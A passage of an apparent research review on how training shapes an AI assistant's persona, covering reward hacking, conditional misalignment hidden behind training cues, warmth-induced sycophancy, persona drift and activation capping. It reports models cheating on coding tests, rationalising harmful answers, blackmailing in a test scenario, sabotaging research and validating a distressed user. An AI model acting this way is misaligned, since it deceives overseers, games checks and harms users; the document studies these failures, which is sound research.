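| Ordinary GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with the default-persona penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The usual KL penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement, because it discourages every change under the training prompt. The new penalty left the model free to improve there, and the hacking almost disappeared even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the hacking so rare that RL seldom rewarded it. In SFT, by contrast, the model still learns the habit because the examples demonstrate it directly. The accuracy figures come from a few runs that varied considerably, so the small gap between ordinary GRPO and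 the new method may be due to chance.

A penalty like this might have slowed the direct spread of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from reusing goblin-filled outputs as example answers.

Confining a habit to one prompt also makes it easy to miss. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the model trained with the session number, misaligned answers under other prompts fell from 49% to 3%, but with the number present they rose from 57% to 69%. A tester who didn't know the number would think the model almost harmless. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem with three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Models that passed the standard tests could still misbehave broadly when the prompt contained a cue from their training, and such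 cues can be hard to predict.

### When one trait changes another

The goblin habit spread across settings, appearing under other prompts too. The effects of training can also spread across traits, so that teaching a model one trait changes another. Emergent misalignment, such as general hostility after training on insecure code, involves both kinds of spread.

Training for warmth is a less dramatic example of how training one trait can change others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to make the replies sound like the user's closest friend but keep every fact unchanged.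 The researchers then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

The warm models made more mistakes on factual questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, and warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. When a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama 70B wrote that it was glad the user had reached out, then agreed that many products can contain it.

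Tests that use only plain questions would underestimate how much warmth training increases errors. Across all four tasks, the training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points when the question stood alone, and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the increase was 11 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. The most useful check was training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across conditions, their error rates ranged from 3 points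 higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm models' extra errors don't come from fine-tuning in general. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

One possible cause is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model learns both habits from human text. On the persona selection view, training on a close friend's words makes the Assistant more like a close friend, including a friend's reluctance to say that a repeated word weakens a poem. The rewriting may also have taught some inaccuracy directly, because GPT-4o could have softened corrections while making them warmer. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies by hand.

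The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may not be inevitable. The training data wasn't specifically designed to show warm disagreement, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of it, such as replies from skilled therapists. Warmth also can't explain every loss of accuracy after character training, because the flourishing version of Qwen did about as badly on common misconceptions as the loving one.

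### What different personas share

A trait can spread from one persona to another only if the two share something inside the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such overlap in models' preferences. They had two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. Using only the default persona's choices, they then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these scores from the model's activations.

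On Gemma, they applied this probe to six other personas created with prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. Kross's preferences were slightly opposed to the default persona's, with a correlation of −0.15. The probe's predictions still had a correlation of +0.24 with Kross's preferences, which is better than would be expected if it had learned only what the default persona likes. For the other five personas too, the probe's predictions matched the persona's preferences better than the default persona's preferences did. Probes trained on any one persona and tested on any other also beat the correlation between the two personas' preferences.

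This is probably because the personas partly share a way of representing that a task is attractive, although they find different tasks attractive. An experiment that added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other supports this. Across the six personas, the chance of choosing the first task was about 95% when the direction was added to that task's activations and about 5% when it was subtracted. In open-ended conversation, steering with the same direction made Kross more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default persona was.

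Shared machinery of this kind would let training affect many personas at once, as the Persona Hierarchy Model requires. But Gilg and colleagues did not find that the default persona had a special role in it. The probes' errors were biased towards the preferences of the persona the probes were trained on. After allowing for that bias, the errors resembled the mathematician's preferences at least as much as the default persona's. This is some evidence against a hierarchy with the default persona at the top, although preferences between tasks may work differently from habits such as mentioning goblins.

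The sharing also has limits. The default persona's probe worked on the character-trained Llama models that Maiya and colleagues released, so it can extend to personas trained into the weights. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into the much larger Qwen model, the default persona's probe had almost no correlation with the sadistic persona's preferences (−0.10), and the reverse test gave +0.05. Pushing along the probe's direction didn't control Qwen's choices either. They suggest that smaller models may have to fit many personas' preferences into the same representation, while larger ones have room to keep them apart.

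## What limited capacity does to the character

A common explanation for why a character is general is that a model has limited room, so it uses one character for everything. Gilg and colleagues' idea that small models have to fit many personas into the same representation is one version of this. But "room" can refer to at least four different limits.

The number of trainable weights limits how complicated a change training can make. The information in the training signal limits what the model can learn about the character its developer wants. The model's total size limits how much it can store, including how many personas. A model's skill limits how well it plays a character it has learned, just as a novelist who isn't witty will struggle to write a witty character.

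A developer might want a model to criticise poems candidly and comfort people in grief, but end up with one that comforts everybody. The adapter may have been too small to learn both behaviours. The raters may have judged too few poems for the difference to show, in which case a bigger adapter would not help. The model might also be too small to distinguish a sad poem from a sad person, or it might recognise that the poem needs criticism but write criticism so vague that it reads as comfort.

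### Weights and bits

A LoRA adapter leaves a table of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096. Together, B and A have 524,288 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has seven such tables, of various shapes, whose rows and columns add up to 81,920. A rank-64 adapter on all of them therefore has 64 × 81,920 × 32 weights, or about 168 million, which is about 2% of the model.

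Preference data contains much less information than this adapter could hold. A comparison between two answers has two possible outcomes, so 100,000 comparisons give at most 100,000 bits about the raters' taste. Even if each weight could store only one bit, the rank-64 adapter could hold nearly 1,700 times as much, and a rank-1 adapter, with 2.6 million weights, could hold 26 times as much.

The comparisons usually carry far less than their maximum, because raters are inconsistent. Take a rater who prefers either warm or plain replies, with equal odds, but picks the preferred kind only 55% of the time. One comparison then gives

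1 + 0.55 × log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits

about which kind the rater prefers. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons on many such questions would give at most about 720 bits, the size of 90 characters of plain text.

The text of the answers carries more information than a rater's choice between them. If 100,000 example answers have 300 tokens each, and each token gives the model one bit it couldn't have predicted, SFT on them supplies 30 million bits. By the same rough measure, that is more than a rank-1 adapter can store, but a rank-64 adapter has room for it. DPO also uses the full text of both answers, which is how a student model can pick up its teacher's vocabulary along with the intended trait. Most of this extra information is about writing style, though, and only the choice between the answers shows what the rater likes.

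Research on reasoning also suggests that RL needs only a small change to the weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026) broke the changes that RL made into rank-1 patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The dominant pattern alone recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew so steadily that they could predict the later result from early training. Both findings held across 13 models and 10 algorithms. Extrapolating from the early stage made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. However, they measured reasoning rather than character, and finding a rank-1 pattern in a finished update doesn't prove that a rank-1 adapter would have learned it.

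Even a rank-1 change can affect some topics more than others. It adds one fixed direction to a weight matrix's output, in proportion to how strongly the input matches one pattern. If that pattern picks out poetry, the change will mostly affect replies about poems. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix in Llama has 224 of these patterns, so even the smallest adapter could in principle give the model one manner for poems and another for tax.

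### What the reward leaves open

When training rewards two manners equally, the starting model can determine which one prevails. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a coding task that earns the same reward whether the model completes it while feeling happy or while feeling distressed. In the paper's simulations, RL could exaggerate whichever manner the model began with.

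This happens because RL strengthens only the answers the model samples. For example, a model might complete a task cheerfully 20% of the time, complete it gloomily 10% of the time, and otherwise fail. The cheerful successes are twice as common, so they receive twice as much reinforcement. Under the simplest RL rule, with a separate adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, cheerful successes outnumber gloomy ones by about 14 to 1 once the model succeeds in 99% of its attempts.

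A KL penalty counteracts this, because the best solution under the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. A run that stops early or uses a weak penalty may never return to that ratio. The model would then seem to have been firmly trained to be cheerful, although cheerfulness never increased its reward.

### The argument for a single character

The argument that limited room leads to a general character has three premises and a conclusion:

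1. Post-training covers a narrow range of situations.
2. Learning separate rules for each situation costs more than learning one rule for all of them.
3. A model can already play many personas, and reusing one is cheaper than building something new.
4. So the model learns one persona and uses it everywhere.

Pre-training teaches a model to write as people with many different goals in many circumstances, and Marks and colleagues argue that the model can easily reuse this ability to write as an assistant. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the assistant behaves as a helpful person could. It doesn't train the model to write strange text, such as text that decodes into movements of robotic arms. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates instead of growing a second set from scratch.

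The premise that training is narrow both helps and hurts the argument. Narrow training leaves the model's behavior undecided in many situations, and a general persona can determine what it does there. But a model that meets only three situations in training needs only three rules, which would take up very little capacity. The argument is most convincing when training covers many situations but has little data about each.

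A separate rule for one kind of situation is worthwhile when it improves predictions by more bits than it takes to specify. As an invented example, suppose picking one of 1,024 manners takes 10 bits. A single manner for 50 situations then takes 10 bits, and a separate one for each takes 500. Suppose also that the general rule is to be warm, because raters choose warm replies 55% of the time, but on tax questions they choose plain replies 55% of the time. A separate rule for tax would improve the prediction of each tax comparison by an average of 0.029 bits, so it would take about 345 such comparisons to make up for the 10 bits. If the preferences were 90–10 instead of 55–45, four comparisons would be enough.

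Statisticians call this trade-off minimum description length. Training a language model may work somewhat as if it calculated this trade-off, though it doesn't. If so, whether the model learns a separate manner for tax questions depends on how many comparisons cover tax and how clear the raters' preference is, not on the number of weights in the adapter.

### Whether narrow rules are too expensive

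When a model becomes broadly misaligned after narrow training, there might be other weights that fit the training data equally well and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such a narrow solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Using one model and one subject, they tried 29 learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which can push a model out of one solution and into another. No run fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere.

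The same study found signs of reuse. A model's activations on a test question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Even the base model's activations could predict this, so the uneven spread of misalignment partly follows distinctions that the model learned in pre-training. The narrow training also shifted activations in fairly similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions.

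Narrow solutions may exist even when a search fails to find them. They do exist for other habits. Zhao and colleagues' KL penalty, for example, confined the goblin habit almost entirely to the training prompt, so the model had the capacity for a narrow habit even though ordinary training didn't produce it.

Models also learn behaviour tied to a context without a penalty. For example, a habit can appear mostly in one persona that is far from the default, and misbehaviour can return only with a cue from training. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* argues that the effects of harmful training don't spread evenly. In its experiments, misalignment appeared more readily when the training and test prompts had a similar underlying structure, and when a prompt left more room for a coherent harmful answer.

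The premise about reuse also has a gap, because a model could reuse several personas as easily as one. It could discuss poems as a workshop tutor and taxes as an accountant, and the only new part would be the router described earlier, which switches between them. The chat format may favour a single persona, because the same markers open the assistant's turn whatever the subject. Zhao and colleagues traced the broad habits to those markers.

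A penalty can produce a narrow habit in the same model that otherwise learns a general character, so lack of room isn't the cause. "Bias towards simple solutions" is therefore a better description than "limited capacity". "Simple" means simple for a model that already represents certain people and situations. The rule "use archaic names for birds and change nothing else" is short in English, but for a model that has read many old books, it may be easier to write as if it were the nineteenth century.

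### Varied training at a fixed cost

Training on more kinds of task increases the pressure on a model to learn separate rules, but it can also favour a single general strategy. The hypothesis that more varied RL favours reward-seeking comes from the toy model in *Physics of RL*. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that Teun van der Weij and colleagues published through Apollo Research, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. They tested it on several RL pipelines.

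A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick for earning reward, which starts as 1% of the model's answers there. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, starts at one in a million. Each training step multiplies the weight of the general strategy by 1.02 in every environment, and multiplies the weight of the current environment's trick by 1.03. After 600 steps in a single environment, the trick has about 3.5 million times the weight of the general strategy. If the 600 steps are split equally across ten environments, each trick gets only 60 of them, and the general strategy has about 2.5 times the weight of the trick in every environment.

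In the toy model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. This threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

All of this holds only if learning carries over from one environment to the next, as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out. If it doesn't, the general strategy in the example also gets only 60 steps in each environment, and the tricks easily outcompete it. The comment adds that some motivations may also become stronger because they improve faster with practice. A model that reasons explicitly about reward might do badly at first but then find better ways to earn it.

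Training favours the general strategy here because it reinforces that strategy more often, even if the model has ample capacity and the tricks are just as simple. The resulting character may also be one that nobody chose. A developer who varies the tasks to make an assistant reliably considerate might instead get one that reliably tries to satisfy its grader, unless considerate behaviour also earns the most reward across those tasks.

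### When a model plays its part badly

Limited skill can make a character look inconsistent even when the model has a settled idea of it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the correct temperature, or may be using the numbers to send a coded message. Only in the third case is the line unrelated to the character. Marks and colleagues think that odd mistakes by AI assistants, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", are usually more like one of the first two cases.

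When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning but began its reply by saying that the sum was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one as someone who knows arithmetic and the other as someone who answers "no" to simple sums because they are probably trick questions.

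Marks and colleagues also use limited capacity to explain why some attacks work. Researchers can use an open model's weights to find strings of near-gibberish that make it comply with harmful requests. The model probably doesn't represent the Assistant as a character who gives in to gibberish. Marks and colleagues compare adding the string to getting an author drunk, which spoils the writing without changing the author's idea of the character.

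Limited capacity could be used to explain almost any behaviour that doesn't fit the character, so the explanation needs to be tested. A limit on skill should affect every persona that needs the skill. If a model can't count letters, then a mathematician, a pirate and the default persona should all miscount the letters in "strawberry". But if a model overlooks weak lines in a text only as the default persona, and finds them when asked to write as a strict editor, it has the skill but tends not to use it as the default persona.

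### Asking one model to be a thousand people

Playing many different people is a much harder test of this skill. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each persona answered a 44-item Big Five personality questionnaire, rated 131 moral scenarios and introduced itself three times. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real people.

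The 44 answers place each person at a point in a 44-dimensional space. The researchers drew a sphere around each real person, reaching as far as one of their near neighbours, and defined coverage as the share of spheres that contained at least one invented person. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. For seven of the eight models, the invented people also differed from one another in fewer independent ways than real people did. The estimated number of dimensions in which neighbouring answers vary was between 4.6 and 7.3 for these models and 14.4 for real people. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, so its personas were varied but did not resemble the real people. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely narrowed the gap.

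Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. It was worse in some ways in models that followed the persona descriptions closely. The researchers took the difference in average scores between personas described as high in a trait and those described as low in it, and divided it by the typical spread within each group. Psychologists consider a result of 2 huge. Every model whose scores closely tracked the descriptions had a result above 6, because it portrayed people with a tendency as caricatures.

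The descriptions may cause some of the clustering. They set each of the five traits at low, neutral or high, which allows only 243 combinations, so a model that used only those levels would produce separate clusters. But when Qwen3-32B answered as each of the 2,058 real people, based on their own profiles, its answers still formed clusters that the human answers didn't.

Limited capacity explains these results poorly, because the same model can give nearly uniform answers on one task and varied answers on another. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to play literary characters, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its questionnaire answers, yet it used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios. But the personas' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral ratings.

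Further training on role-play lowered coverage. Llama's fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after SFT on literary characters. Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar SFT, and a version that had also been through RL scored 0.38. But other measures improved. The version with RL used the questionnaire's five options almost as evenly as people do, so its answers were more varied but less like those of the people in the sample.

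Adding detail to a persona's description can make the problem worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. For each persona, they averaged a model's activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured the distance between these averages. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell by about 60% from the simplest descriptions to the richest. Changing the length or wording of the prompts had much less effect, so they suspect the attributes interfere with one another.

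Activations can move closer together without making behaviour more alike, but the behavioural results were consistent with the activation results. Across several industries, personas with only an age and a gender predicted customers' behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts. Some combinations of attributes performed much better than others with the same number of attributes, which a simple limit on the number of details wouldn't explain.

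### Whether larger models are more consistent

The three Qwen3 models in Xiao and colleagues' study allow a rough comparison by size, though the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. In the table, fidelity is the correlation between the trait levels in the descriptions and the personas' scores. Exaggeration is the difference, described above, between high and low personas. The last column gives the share of variation in writing style that comes from differences between personas rather than between one persona's three introductions.

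| Model | Coverage | Fidelity | Exaggeration | Style due to persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.34 |

The largest model followed the descriptions best, but it exaggerated them most and covered less of the human range than the smallest. Its personas also had less distinctive styles. The last column resembles the comparison between Birch and Cedar. A high value means that a reader who knows the persona can predict much of how the next introduction will sound. By that measure, the smallest model's personas were the most consistent. But on the moral scenarios, that model gave nearly the same answer whichever persona it was playing, and on 17 of the 131 scenarios every persona gave the same rating.

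Other studies found advantages for larger models. In Han and colleagues' tests, the largest models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour somewhat better. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, a 110-billion-parameter model followed rules missing from its example assignments more often than a 27-billion-parameter one. But the models in these comparisons differed in developer, training data and model family as well as size. Even the three Qwen3 models may have had different post-training. Their scores are also for personas set by a prompt, which may be less stable than a default persona trained into the weights.

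A cleaner experiment would train several sizes of one base model on the same character data, then sample each many times in every context. If larger models can learn more separate manners, the variance between contexts should grow with size when the data calls for different manners. If size mainly improves skill, the variance within each context should shrink as size increases.

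## Whether the character holds in long conversations, agent work and later training

Most of the experiments so far test a model on a single question or a short exchange, soon after the training that shaped it. In practice, a conversation can run for hours, the model may be operating tools instead of chatting, and its developer may train it further for other purposes. A character that seems stable in a short test could change in any of these situations.

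### A direction for the default persona

To follow a character through a conversation, researchers need a measurement they can take at every reply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one in *The Assistant Axis*, using the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They started with 275 roles, including a lawyer, a debugger, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they put the same 240 questions to the model under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because different characters should answer it differently. A judge model picked out the answers that fully played the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over those answers. They also collected 1,200 answers from the default persona, with a neutral system prompt or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference between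 the averages:

Assistant Axis = average for the default persona − average over all the roles

This makes it a persona vector for the default persona. Projecting a reply's activations onto this vector gives a number that is higher when the model is closer to its default persona.

The researchers checked the result with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For the roles, that direction was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models. The default persona sat almost at the extreme of one end, near characters such as reviewers and consultants, while fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards lay towards the other. Moving a model's activations along the axis also changed its behaviour. Qwen normally answers "Qwen" when it is told to act as a debugger and asked its name. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the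 default end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed within the usual range of the default persona during coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user.

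Length alone doesn't explain this. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near its default persona. The model drifted when users confided something painful, pressed it to reflect on itself, demanded to know what its experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular voice. A poet who asks how to fix the second "sad" would probably keep the model in its usual character, but the model may start to drift if the poet goes on to explain why the town is so sad.

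A model can also drift back to its default character. In one conversation, a user had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered a series of unethical requests. After several ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the default range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The researchers gave the models 2,750 opening exchanges in various roles, each followed by one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default persona, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default persona, and models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved, but we have to read the replies to learn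 what it has moved towards. A model that flatters every poet might also score as perfectly stable, because the axis doesn't detect faults in the default persona.

The worst conversations changed gradually. In one, Qwen began with cautious answers to a simulated user who became convinced that they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience. By the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen was calling them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise a mental health emergency.

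### Holding a model near its default persona

If drift causes some of this behaviour, preventing the drift should reduce it. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the model's position on the axis, a technique they call activation capping. At selected layers, they replaced the activations h with

h − v × min(projection of h onto v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 3 and the projection has fallen to 2. The smaller of −1 and 0 is −1, so the formula adds one unit of v and the projection returns to 3. If the projection is 4, the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The technique therefore leaves a model alone until it drifts past the limit.

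The researchers chose a minimum near the default persona's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tried 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without an assigned character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations, the capped models responded more cautiously and suggested contact with other people.

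A 60% reduction from rates that high would still leave harmful answers to between a quarter and a third of the prompts. The researchers also picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may be slightly overstated. None of the four ability tests involved fiction, which can require the model to move away from its default persona. If a playwright asks for a cruel landlord, capping might make the character too mild.

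The users in these conversations were simulated, and the three models are old and were not trained to reason. It is unclear whether current assistants drift as easily.

### Assigned personas fade towards the default

By contrast, a persona that a developer assigns in the system prompt tends to give way to the default persona over a long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, to seven models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about itself, and in the rest, the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

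Generating a new long conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers saved each conversation, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the test questions at each point. This shows how the same model, in the same role, answers the same question as the conversation gets longer.

The models gradually lost the character's style and knowledge and more often referred to themselves as AI. Their answers to a Big Five questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no assigned persona. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the model with the persona from the model without it. The loss was greater when users asked for practical help. Larger models lost less, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

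The change affected safety as well as voice. At first, models with an assigned persona complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the persona faded, their refusals of harmful requests rose towards the usual level, but in the interviews they also refused more harmless requests. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch from a television drama, at first advised on staging a fictional massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds.

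None of the conversations exceeded the models' context windows. A common explanation for drift is that the system prompt carries less weight as other text accumulates. A 200-token description is a fifth of a 1,000-token conversation but 0.2% of a 100,000-token one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that proposed this mechanism after finding significant changes within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that result came from Llama 2 70B talking to itself, so some of the change may have come from the two copies influencing each other.

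The two lines of research are consistent if a conversation's topic matters as much as its length. Practical requests draw a model towards its default persona, which keeps an ordinary assistant steady but erodes an assigned character. Emotional or introspective conversations draw a model away from its default persona. A tutor whose prompt tells it to ask questions instead of giving answers would be especially vulnerable, because its pupils keep making practical requests. By the end of a long lesson, it might be giving them the correct answers.

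### From chat to agent work

Developers do much of their character training on chat, so agent work tests whether the character depends on that format. In May 2026, researchers ran this test on the character-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that Maiya and colleagues had released. They tested ten of the eleven personas, leaving out the misaligned one because they couldn't get its weights.

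They placed each model in a simulated office task with a long system prompt and a set of tools. The model called tools and received invented results until it sent an email. They then gave the body of the email to the classifier that had identified the personas in chat. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, averaged over the ten personas. Guessing among eleven personas would score about 0.09.

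| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Chat, full character training | 0.94 (Llama), 0.86 (Qwen), 0.91 (Gemma) |
| Emails, full character training | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| Emails, DPO stage only | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Emails, no character training | about chance |

Character training still clearly affected the emails somewhat, and the introspection stage strengthened the effect. But most of the recognisable persona was gone, and the loss varied greatly between personas.

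One reader objected that the tools might not be the cause. An email usually goes out in the user's name, so a model may write it in a plainer voice even without tools. Asking the same models to write emails in an ordinary chat would separate the two explanations. The classifier is another possible cause, because it learned to recognise personas from chat replies and might miss the same persona in an email.

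A plain email may be what the user wants, since few people would want even a sarcastic assistant to be sarcastic to their clients. The test measured voice, not which tools a model chose or whether it reported its work honestly. A model could stop joking in agent work and still be honest, or the reverse.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on much longer agent work, using coding sessions. Many of the models drifted, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed in up to 1,500 steps. Neither a model's developer nor whether it had been trained in reasoning predicted how much it would drift. Lu and colleagues had found that models were stable in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns.

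Long coding sessions often use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary to save space. Compaction did not reliably restore the default persona, perhaps because a summary can carry over the altered tone. Inserting a single "anchor" into the session largely restored the persona.

Values trained in chat can also fail to transfer to agent work. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training against harmful behaviour used chat without tools. This was enough for chat, but in the fictional test with the engineer, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was that safety training hadn't covered such situations. The model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story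 about an AI. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the trained character was partly tied to that name.

Scores on the agent tests improved faster when Kutasov and colleagues made small changes to the chat data, adding tool descriptions to the training prompts and making the system prompts more varied. This happened even though the tools were no use for the requests and every conversation was still with a person. Claude models since Haiku 4.5, trained with several such changes, have not blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on a known scenario is limited evidence about other agent work.

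### When later training rewards the opposite

Further training is a harder test than a new setting, because it changes the weights that encode the character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a character into gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, then rewarded the model for breaking its own rules.

The constitution's five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so the researchers could easily measure how well the training had worked. They trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on example answers, and finally with RL in which a judge scored how well replies followed the rules. By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

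In the first experiment, further RL rewarded answers to certain harmful requests. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests at the start and 82% after 60 steps, halfway through the run. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up with the original by step 120. Grading answers to some of the other prompts against the constitution slowed the rise further, but these models still reached 65%.

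A character can delay a rewarded behaviour without preventing it. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of breaking a rule by 1.1. A model that initially breaks the rule 8% of the time passes 50% after 26 steps, and one that starts at 1% passes it after 49. But the rule itself may not have caused the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the others.

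The character-trained models still referred to their rules when they broke them. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included a justification for why the rules didn't apply, such as that a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same RL. Reminding the character-trained models of the constitution did not restore their refusals.

The second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution made no difference. Those questions were ordinary single-turn chat, so this may be another case of a trait not carrying over from chat to agent work.

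Explaining the rules didn't help either. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from America's interests. All three led to about the same amount of harm after training. Kutasov and colleagues had much better results when replies explained why an option was wrong, but their examples discussed the ethics of each situation, and they didn't go on to reward the opposite behaviour. Protecting America's lead in AI is also a rather weak reason to avoid harm, and a more convincing one might work better.

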